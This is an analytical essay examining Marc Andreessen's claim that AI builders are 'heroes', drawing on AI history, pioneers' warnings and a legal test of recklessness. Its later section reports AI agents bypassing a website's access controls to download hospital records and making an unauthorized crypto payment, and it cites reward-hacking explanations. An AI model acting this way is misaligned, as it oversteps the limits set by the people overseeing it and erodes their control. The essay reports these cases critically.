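# Marc Andreessen's claim that the people building AI are "heroes," not "reckless villains"

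## The essay and its closing passage

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* is an essay of nearly 7,000 words defending artificial intelligence and the people who build it. Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, published it on June 6, 2023 on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in technology start-ups, including AI companies. The Free Press, an online news outlet, also ran it, under the title *AI Will Save the World*. The essay ends with two short paragraphs under the heading "Legends and Heroes." In the first, Andreessen honors the researchers who developed the ideas behind AI from the 1940s on. In the second, he defends the engineers who are building AI systems now and complains of an attempt to make them look like "reckless villains."

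By then, Andreessen had been well known in the technology industry for thirty years. As a student at the University of Illinois, he led the team that made Mosaic, an early graphical web browser. Soon after its release in 1993, millions of people were using it to reach the World Wide Web (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He later co-founded Netscape, one of the first companies to bring the web to the commercial world, and then the venture capital firm. He also had a following as an essayist, chiefly for "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) and "It's Time to Build" (2020).

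Andreessen's reason for writing about AI was openly political. A few weeks after the essay came out, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asked him whom it was for, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. Andreessen answered first that the technology industry has a duty to explain what it is doing. Then he described his frustration with an "anti-AI movement" that he considered unscientific and hysterical. People could hold whatever opinions they liked, he said, but "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington," as well as in Brussels and other capitals, and he felt he had to answer the demands for new laws.

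Those demands also came from inside the industry. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, had urged a Senate subcommittee in May to regulate the technology.

### The case for AI and the charge of panic

Andreessen begins by defining AI as a computer program like any other, owned and controlled by people. Unlike other programs, he writes, it supplies intelligence, which he regards as the source of nearly everything good in human life. He argues that smarter people do better at school and work, live longer and settle conflicts more easily. He estimates that intelligence applied to science and industry has raised the standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He expects AI to multiply that intelligence, giving every child an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist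 and military commander a capable adviser, and raising productivity and wages. He concludes that developing and spreading AI is "a moral obligation." This conclusion supports the essay's ending, because people who are fulfilling a duty to future generations are easier to present as heroes.

In his margin notes on the essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs objects that Andreessen lists what intelligence has achieved but leaves out what it has destroyed, even though science and mathematics also produced weapons.

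Andreessen attributes the widespread fear of AI to a moral panic, a "social contagion" that convinces people a new technology will destroy society or the whole world. He says electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off such panics, and he refers readers to Pessimists Archive, a project that documents them. He concedes that new technologies have often done real harm, so the existence of a panic does not prove that there is nothing to worry about. But he objects that panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly.

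The concession is significant because the fear could be correct even if the charge of panic is true. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, why those people are missing from the archive. The question is fair, because a collection of false alarms cannot show how often alarms are false.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen borrows a scheme from economics to explain who is behind the calls for regulation. Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, benefited two groups. "Baptists," often devout Christians, sincerely believed that drink was ruining the country's morals, and they got the reform they wanted. "Bootleggers" sold illegal liquor and made fortunes because the ban had shut down their legal competitors.

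In the AI debate, Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI poses an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. His Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded their companies from start-ups and from open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He names no executive, but Altman is a likely target. On the day the essay appeared, Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, noted that Altman had recommended licensing AI systems above a certain level of capability. Altman also said he opposed regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules that only they can meet.

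Andreessen warns that the Bootleggers win, so even Baptists who are right end up providing cover for other people's profits. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail," but he says the big banks turned the law to their own advantage and are now much larger than before.

So far this is a recognizable argument about regulation, and one can accept it without thinking any less of the Baptists. But Andreessen then stretches the second category. "A cynic would suggest," he writes, that some apparent Baptists are Bootleggers as well, namely those who draw salaries or grants from universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets to attack AI. Later in the essay the cynic has gone, and Andreessen states in his own voice that AI safety experts and ethicists "are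 paid to be doomers." (A "doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe.)

This accusation differs from the original one, in which the bootlegger profits because a law keeps his competitors out of the market. A researcher on a university salary gets no such protection from a law on AI. The only similarity is that money is involved, as it is for anyone who invests in AI. Andreessen's evidence is also thin. For the universities, he links to a Stanford report. Jacobs followed the link and found researchers already on Stanford's staff who had described many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

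### Five risks, China and a plan

Andreessen grants that it is not enough to impugn people's motives, and he promises to take the arguments on their merits. He goes through five risks and rejects four of them:

- **AI will kill everyone.** He calls this a category error, because a program is not alive and has no goals of its own.
- **AI will ruin society through hate speech and misinformation.** He treats this fear as cover for censorship.
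- **AI will take all the jobs.** This rests, he says, on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work.
- **AI will cause crippling inequality.** He replies that the owners of a technology earn the most by selling it to everybody.
- **AI will help bad people do bad things.** This one he accepts. He would meet it by enforcing existing criminal law and by putting AI to work in defense, for instance against cyberattacks.

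On the first risk, he soon moves from the merits to his opponents' motives, which he says he will question "as well." He gives three explanations for their warnings: some of them are paid, some belong to what he calls an apocalypse cult, and some, who are "actually building and funding AI," exaggerate its dangers to boast about the importance of their own work. The last group is awkward for him because it puts some of the people who build AI among the alarmists.

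After discussing the five risks, Andreessen turns to the danger he calls the greatest, which is that China will dominate AI instead of the United States and its allies. He believes China's government wants AI for authoritarian control. He therefore argues that large companies and start-ups should both build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can," with no government protection from competition, and that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. He wants governments to work with companies to use AI against misuse and other problems such as disease, and to join with the private sector and the scientific establishment to keep the West ahead of China. He ends with "It's time to build," the title of his 2020 essay.

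Andreessen's argument ends at this point, but the essay continues for two more paragraphs. Guzman reported the contest with China as the essay's close.

### Legends and heroes

Andreessen introduces the two closing paragraphs as "two simple statements." Each has four sentences and a similarly worded verdict, "legends, every one" in the first and "heroes, every one" in the second. The similarity makes it easy to read them as one statement about one group of people.

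In the first paragraph, Andreessen writes that AI began in the 1940s, at the same time as the computer. The first scientific paper on neural networks, which are computing systems made of many simple connected units and the basis of current AI models, came out in 1943. "Entire generations of AI scientists" were born, studied and worked over the following 80 years, he writes, and "in many cases passed away" before the payoff arrived, and he calls these scientists legends.

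This is a tribute, mostly to the dead, for long work without reward. Andreessen does not mention what any of these scientists thought about the dangers of AI. He does not defend them either, because nobody in the essay has attacked them. The words "in many cases" also allow for pioneers who were still alive in 2023, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were issuing warnings about AI that spring. Andreessen told the history the same way in *Latent Space's Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (2026), a podcast interview in which he presented current AI as the payoff of an "80-year overnight success."

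The second paragraph begins with its longest sentence, which contains most of what people remember from the passage. Andreessen writes that "growing legions of engineers" are working on AI today. Many are young, and they "may have had grandparents or even great-grandparents" who helped to create its ideas. This guess about ancestry is the passage's only link between the two groups. He then turns from praising the engineers to accusing their critics, saying the engineers are working against "a wall of fear-mongering and doomerism" that is trying to "paint them as reckless villains."

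Andreessen then writes, "I do not believe they are reckless or villains." He is right to separate the two words, because they call for different answers. A villain has bad motives, but someone with good intentions can still be reckless by knowingly taking a substantial risk without justification. Andreessen gives no reason here for rejecting either description. Presumably he thinks he already has, since if AI cannot have goals and the fear of extinction is a superstition, the engineers are not taking the risk their critics have in mind. His denial of recklessness therefore depends on whether his earlier treatment of that risk is sound.

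"They are heroes, every one" is a much stronger claim than that the engineers are not villains. Most people are neither, so showing that the engineers aren't villains doesn't show that they are heroes. The words "every one" are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. By Andreessen's own account, some of the people building AI are Baptists who exaggerate its dangers to glorify their work, and any of them who are engineers would have to be heroes too. Jacobs rejects the word "heroes" as an absurd abuse of language and thinks none of the engineers qualify.

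In the last sentence, Andreessen writes that he and his firm are "thrilled to back as many of them as we can" and pledges to stand by them "100%." Backing from a venture capitalist usually means money. In the standard legal notice directly below, the firm states that the views in the essay are those of the individual who expressed them, not its own.

### Who said "reckless villains"?

Andreessen neither names nor quotes a critic who calls AI engineers reckless villains. He attributes the charge to a "wall." The passage has two links, one to a history of cybernetics and the other to the 1943 paper, and both support the tribute. Elsewhere he links to sources freely. On the fear of extinction, for example, he links to news coverage of Hinton's departure from Google and to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. Neither "reckless" nor "villain" occurs in the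 essay before the final paragraph. The fears he discusses before then are about what AI might do, or what criminals and hostile governments might do with it, and hardly concern the engineers' character.

"Reckless villains" is Andreessen's own description of how critics portray these engineers. It might still be fair, since the open letters of spring 2023 called for a pause in the most advanced work and compared the risk from AI with that of nuclear war. An engineer could reasonably take this as an accusation of recklessness. But an opponent's paraphrase is weak evidence of what the critics said, and presenting it as a quotation from them would be misleading.

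Retellings tend to lose this. Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of the essay, states that today's engineers "aren't reckless villains—they're heroes continuing 80 years of AI research." It omits the critics, so a reader cannot tell who supposedly called the engineers villains. It also omits AI's pioneers, whom Andreessen calls legends, and keeps only a span of years that gives today's engineers a pedigree. These omissions make it easy to arrive at the common version, in which the pioneers are "heroes, not reckless villains." That version is wrong both because Andreessen uses a different word for the pioneers and because he never suggests that anyone thinks them villains.

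Aktagon's summary also changes the pledge to "We should support them completely," which makes it sound as if Andreessen ended by asking the public for support. In the original sentence, he commits only himself and his firm.

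## The tribute to the pioneers, and what they said about danger

Most of the history in Andreessen's tribute is right. Two researchers published a paper on neural networks in 1943, current AI descends from their idea, and many of the people who worked on it died before it succeeded. But Andreessen leaves out that some of the most eminent pioneers, including Alan Turing, expected that thinking machines might one day be hard to control.

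### The 1943 paper

The paper is *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught mathematician of 20. They were writing about the brain, with no machine in mind, and wanted to know what a network of nerve cells could compute if each cell could only fire or stay silent.

A unit in their model obeys two rules. It has a threshold, which is the number of excitatory inputs that must be active together to make it fire. It is also subject to a veto, because one active inhibitory input keeps it silent however many excitatory inputs are active. Take a unit with two excitatory inputs, each worth 1 when active and 0 when silent, and no inhibitory ones. It fires if the sum of its inputs is at least as large as its threshold:

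| Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum | Fires with threshold 2? | Fires with threshold 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes |

The unit computes the logical operation AND with a threshold of 2 and OR with a threshold of 1. If the second input is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, the unit computes "the first and not the second."

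McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of units like these can implement a large class of logical expressions. As an example, they designed a net that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there longer. They also noted that a net with a tape and scanners could compute everything computable by a Turing machine, the idealized computer that Turing had described in 1936.

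McCulloch and Pitts's model does not learn. One of the paper's five assumptions is that the structure of the net never changes, so a designer has to choose every connection and threshold. McCulloch and Pitts knew that brains learn, and they showed that a fixed net containing loops could imitate a net with changeable connections, but they added that they did not think learning really worked this way.

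In today's networks, each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A training program sets the weights, not engineers. It compares the network's output with examples, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The units also give graded outputs instead of all-or-none ones, which lets the program calculate which way to adjust each weight. Current language models have additional machinery, most importantly the transformer, a 2017 design in which the network calculates which parts of a text are relevant to which others.

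Andreessen is right to call neural networks "the architecture of the AI we have today" in the sense that today's AI belongs to that broad family, but its design is very different from the 1943 one.

His claim that this was the "first" such paper is also a little generous. Nicolas Rashevsky, who led the Chicago group in which Pitts worked, had published mathematical models of nerve activity in the 1930s, and McCulloch and Pitts added the logic. Still, the historian Abraham observes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians and scientists often treat their paper as a landmark in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

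### The long wait

The saddest part of the tribute, that pioneers died before their work paid off, is accurate. Turing died in 1954, at 41. Pitts and McCulloch died within months of each other in 1969. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built the perceptron, an early network that learned from examples, died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday. David Rumelhart came closest to seeing the payoff. In 1986, he, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularized backpropagation, the method behind most training today. He died in March 2011, about eighteen months before a network built by Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by such a margin that much of the field changed direction.

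Governments paid for most of this work, often through their armed forces. The US Navy supported Rosenblatt's perceptron, and the American military services jointly funded the MIT laboratory where McCulloch and Pitts later worked. Venture capital played almost no part. Andreessen does not mention this, though it complicates his ending, which honors the pioneers and then promises his firm's backing for their successors.

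The wait was long partly because the field turned against neural networks. A single unit of the kind Rosenblatt trained cannot compute "one or the other, but not both." To do so, it must fire when either input is active alone, so each input's weight must reach the threshold by itself. The threshold must be above zero, or the unit would fire with no input. But then the two weights together come to at least twice the threshold, so the unit also fires when both inputs are active, which it shouldn't.

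Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this sort in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Networks with several layers of units avoid these limits, but researchers at the time had no good way to train them. Funding and researchers went mainly to symbolic AI, which uses handwritten rules and facts. Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s and faded again before the breakthrough of 2012.

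Andreessen gave a longer version of this history in his 2026 interview with Latent Space. He said that neural networks had been controversial for 60 or 70 years, that the scientists who worked on them were "fundamentally correct," and that many died without seeing the result. He named only Allen Newell, who died in 1992, and John McCarthy, who died in 2011. They are strange choices because both built their careers on symbolic AI, the rival approach, so the success of neural networks hardly proves them right.

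He also dated the Dartmouth conference on AI to 1955 and said the National Science Foundation funded it. McCarthy and his colleagues wrote their proposal in 1955, but they met in 1956, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid. These slips are forgivable in conversation. "Legends, every one" is similarly inaccurate, because it glosses over eighty years of quarreling and gives the same praise to people who helped push neural networks aside and people who kept believing in them.

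Andreessen said in the interview that something about AI makes people in the field "both excessively utopian and excessively apocalyptic." His firm reposted the episode on April 3 as *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), with a summary that also faulted both utopians and doomers, for expecting change to come too fast. He had attributed the fear of extinction mostly to greed, vanity and a Californian cult in his 2023 essay, but in the interview he treats it as an old habit of the researchers themselves, which is much closer to the historical record.

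### What the founders said

Turing discussed the danger in May 1951, in a BBC radio talk called *Can Digital Computers Think?* He believed somebody would probably find a way to program a computer to behave like a brain. He said a machine that can think "might think more intelligently than we do," and asked where that would leave people. He thought humans as a species would "feel greatly humbled" even if they kept such machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments.

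Turing compared the prospect of machines superseding humans with that of the pig or the rat doing so, but said the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, he said, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years, and he called it "remote but not astronomically remote." He declined to comfort his listeners by claiming that some human trait could never be imitated by a machine. In another talk from about the same time, he said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

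Turing nevertheless closed the broadcast by saying that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they think. He was a pioneer who took the danger seriously and favored the research anyway, so he does not fit Andreessen's division into builders and doomers.

Turing also addressed an argument that Andreessen would make seventy years later, that AI is only code that people control. He agreed that a machine can do only what people order it to do. But he said people may give an order without knowing its consequences, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. His point applies even more strongly to modern networks, because their weights are set by training and not written by hand.

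Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, based a full warning on the same point. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was a program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the person who had programmed it. He argued that machines can be "both effective and dangerous" because they may act faster than people can understand them, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

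Wiener warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he noticed. He also warned that a machine that had learned strategy from a war game might win the war on points but sacrifice the nation. He concluded that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

Wiener's argument is a serious difficulty for Andreessen's reply to the fear of extinction, which is that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. The argument requires only a machine that quickly pursues the target people have given it when that target is wrong. Such a machine need not be alive, and the bottle factory isn't, so Andreessen's reply does not answer Wiener. Wiener did not show that such a mistake could end in extinction, and that step needs further argument.

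Norbert Wiener was still warning about the danger shortly before his death in 1964. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude. He said the danger came from intellectual laziness.

Andreessen knew about Wiener's fears. Where he writes that the present panic is "not even the first for AI," he links to a Pessimists Archive article on Wiener. The article's web address, visible in Jacobs's annotated copy of the essay, includes the phrase "the original AI doomer," referring to Wiener. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* makes the same point but also describes him as a pioneer whose work laid the foundations of the current boom. The tribute at the end of the essay links to a history of cybernetics. Andreessen therefore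 uses Wiener as an example of panic near the beginning of the essay and, by any reasonable reading, includes him among the legends he honors at the end.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, added a different argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion." He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

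That proviso is the warning, and Good did not say how to satisfy it. Yet he opened the same paper by writing that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he reportedly wondered whether "survival" should have been "extinction."

The best-placed skeptic among the pioneers was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program that Wiener used as evidence. He replied to Wiener in 1960 that a machine has no will of its own and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, which is very nearly Andreessen's position. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man." He was harsher in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), writing that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified.

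In the same comments, though, Samuel recalled that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers. Samuel attributed this partly to Wiener's belief that they would always be severely limited. The progress of the following decades had overturned that belief, so Wiener's calm had rested partly on a mistake. The computers of 1981 were also a poor test of fears about machines that can outthink people, because nobody had yet built such a machine.

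The tribute gives the false impression that the founders did the work and only other people feared the results. Turing, Wiener and Good voiced such fears themselves. Their eminence does not make them right, and they were speculating about machines they had never seen.

### The living pioneers

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. In his essay on the a16z website, Andreessen concedes that some "true believers" in killer AI are "actual innovators of the technology." He does not name them, but he links to articles that do, including the coverage of Hinton's departure from Google and the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*, which reported that Bengio would have put safety ahead of usefulness had he realized how fast AI would develop.

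Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that the headline was wrong and that he never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He had been trying to describe a psychological challenge he was facing. He also asks why leading researchers who are rational and share humanist values disagree so strongly about AI's catastrophic risks, and he recommends humility.

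Andreessen attributes the warnings of people who build AI to vanity. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's response to Robert Oppenheimer's anguish over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

The quotation is best treated as an anecdote. Oppenheimer did say in a 1947 lecture that the physicists had "known sin," and von Neumann's retort fits that remark. But the retort circulates in more than one version, including "Sometimes someone confesses a sin in order to take credit for it," as one would expect of a line passed on from memory.

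It is also an odd thing for Andreessen to cite. Even if Oppenheimer was vain, the bomb was as dangerous as he said. Von Neumann had similar worries, and in 1955 he published an essay in *Fortune* titled "Can We Survive Technology?"

Andreessen also says to "watch their actions, not their words." This is a good test for executives who warn about AI while building it. Hinton's and Bengio's actions have mostly matched their warnings.

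Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he gave up less than a younger man would have. He had also invested in Cohere, an AI start-up, which supports Andreessen's side. But he kept speaking out after he had the attention. He supported a California bill in 2024 to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, used his Nobel Prize speech that December to warn about AI, and in October 2025 signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

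Bengio changed his work more thoroughly. He signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause, and then chaired the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the evidence with the backing of some 30 governments. Its second edition came out in February 2026. He is still building AI, now through LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to address the dangers he had warned about. It is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

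Worried researchers probably could not have satisfied Andreessen whatever they did. If they keep building AI, he can say they are boasting, and if they move to safety work, they join the profession he describes as "paid to be doomers."

LeCun disagrees with both of his fellow laureates. He has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence as "complete B.S.," and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs, on the view that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that alarm about superintelligence is premature because these models lack a real understanding of the physical world and cannot plan properly. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will be able to give more capable systems safe objectives and built-in guardrails.

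The argument from present weakness reassured Wiener in 1952, but it weakens as the systems improve. The argument from design is more durable, but it depends on engineers choosing the right objectives and ensuring that the machines keep to them, which Wiener doubted they could be sure of doing. It also gives Andreessen less support than he might like, since the machines LeCun hopes to build would have goals. LeCun expects them to be safe because people will have designed those goals well.

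## Are today's engineers reckless?

The three best-known warnings about AI from the spring of 2023 were an open letter asking for a pause, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in TIME, and a one-sentence statement on extinction. None of them contains the word "reckless" or "villain." The letter and the article describe conduct that many readers would call reckless, so Andreessen's paraphrase is partly fair. But none of the three accuses engineers of bad motives, and people who build AI signed both the letter and the statement.

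### What the critics had said

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The letter's signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They wrote that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that even their creators could not understand or reliably control.

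The open letter called for a pause that would let other research continue and existing products stay on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. The early signers included Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and started a rival company in 2023, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI.

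Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. If the field had to meet the engineering standards of an ordinary bridge, he said, it "would be shut down tomorrow." He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by airstrikes on rogue data centers if necessary.

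He described the researchers more sympathetically than his policy might suggest. Many of them privately expect a catastrophe, he wrote, but keep going because they believe others would carry on if they quit. He called this a collective action problem and asked the rest of humanity to help the industry solve it. Continuing despite a danger they can see is close to the legal meaning of recklessness, but researchers who feel trapped are not villains.

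Andreessen also overstates what Yudkowsky proposed. He writes that believers in killer AI are arguing for restrictions that go as far as "nuclear war." Yudkowsky's proposal was extreme: he wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Two days later, he added that he had never suggested using nuclear weapons.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published a week before Andreessen's essay, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. It accused nobody of anything. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI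 Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so did scientists behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and behind every version of GPT, but Meta's leaders did not.

So some of the engineers whom Andreessen wanted to protect from "a wall of fear-mongering" had helped to build it.

### What would make an engineer reckless

The *Model Penal Code* defines a person as reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk." Ignoring the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the code in 1962 as a template for criminal law, and many US states have borrowed from it. Its definition is also useful outside court, because it focuses the accusation on what someone knew and whether the risk was worth taking.

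The legal definition of recklessness includes the word "unjustifiable" because some terrible risks are worth taking. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reproduces an example from the code's drafters. A surgeon performs an operation that he knows will very likely kill the patient, but he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. He isn't reckless, because the risk is justified.

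Anna and Ben are two hypothetical engineers who do the same job on the same AI model. Both joined because they want to cure diseases, and both are honest and kind. Anna sees no chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, while Ben thinks there is a 5% chance that it will kill everyone.

Anna cannot be reckless under this test, because she does not see the risk and so cannot consciously disregard it. But she may be negligent, which under the code means failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk that she should have been aware of. Whether she is negligent depends on how good her reasons are for seeing no danger. In everyday speech, people often call negligence reckless too.

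Ben can be reckless. He knows about the risk, and it is certainly substantial, because a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average. Whether he is reckless then depends on whether the benefits justify the risk. His wish to cure diseases counts, because the code requires a jury to consider the purpose of the conduct. But the jury must weigh that purpose against the size of the risk and whether there are safer ways to get the same cures. The surgeon's defense is also harder for Ben to use, because he is endangering all of humanity, which is not otherwise about to die and has not consented to the risk.

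Anna and Ben have the same motives and get different verdicts, so good motives alone don't show that someone isn't reckless. This weakens Andreessen's closing passage, where he praises the engineers without saying what they know or what precautions they take. The omission matters especially for the engineers and executives who signed the extinction statement, because they cannot claim, as Anna can, that they were unaware of the danger.

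### The claim that AI has no goals

Andreessen defends the engineers with his earlier claim that AI has no goals of its own. If that means AI cannot turn on people, Anna is right and Ben is mistaken.

Andreessen argues on the a16z website that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution have primed them to, and that AI has no such history. He also complains that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Two years later, he was still explaining why AI is best understood as code, according to the podcast summary *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025).

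Andreessen is right that AI has not evolved a survival instinct. But his conclusion follows only if evolution is the sole source of goals, and engineers can also train a system to reach a target by rewarding it for getting closer. A chess program is not alive and presumably feels nothing, but it will get around almost any defense to reach checkmate, so its lack of desires does not protect its opponent.

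One of the sharper replies came from Point Nine, another venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* endorses everything Andreessen says about the benefits of AI, but criticizes his sentence about goals for packing so many questionable assumptions into so few words. Its counterexample resembles Wiener's bottle factory on a far larger scale. In this well-known thought experiment, people tell a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts all available matter, including them, into paperclips.

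Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, disputed the claim about control. He pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. People can build and own a machine with good intentions and still lose control of it.

In 2023, both sides argued mostly from analogies, but there is now direct evidence. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and the company often discovered them months later. In one case, after a government website blocked an agent's request for data, the agent got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed records. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not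 given it. Both models went ahead even though their written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical.

Forlini also quotes an explanation from Yoshua Bengio that doesn't depend on evolution or desires. During training, a scoring program rewards an agent for completing its task. If the agent cheats undetected, it still gets the reward, and training makes that kind of cheating more likely.

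These cases seriously weaken Andreessen's argument. The agents pursued targets past the barriers people had set up, which is all that "having a goal" needs to mean for safety. People built and owned the agents but did not fully control them. The cases also partly meet his demand for a testable hypothesis, because researchers can measure how often agents exceed their permissions and whether the rate falls as models improve.

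An engineer who says today that AI cannot act against its makers' wishes has much weaker grounds than Anna would have had in 2023. But these incidents do not prove that AI will kill everyone, and Ben's 5% is still a guess. The agents were trying to finish their assigned tasks, and an unauthorized download is far less serious than extinction.

### What the builders say

Ben's number is not unusual. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Most respondents also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

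Only about 15% of the people invited to take the survey did so, many respondents did not work at the leading labs, and skill at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. Grace and her colleagues also collected the answers in the fall of 2023, before the agents and the incidents of 2026. Still, a typical respondent was both hopeful about AI and aware of a risk that would be intolerable in almost any other industry. Andreessen leaves little room for such a person, because he would have to call the hope heroic and attribute the fear to a cult.

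In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading labs, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Six withheld their names. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments or the public. They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns and not to punish people who go public when other routes fail. Their complaint about the companies shows why a single verdict on "the people building AI" is too crude, since an engineer may see a risk, try to report it and fail to persuade an executive.

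Some employees have since become more worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, but others think the companies should stop training new models. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

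Because this evidence comes from anonymous sources rather than a survey, "many" could mean a small share of the staff. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But anyone who holds these views and keeps training more powerful models is aware of the risk, so the only remaining question is whether taking it is justified.

There is also evidence of caution. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. After the agent incidents, OpenAI also cut models off from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and two months later he announced a delay at his own company, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

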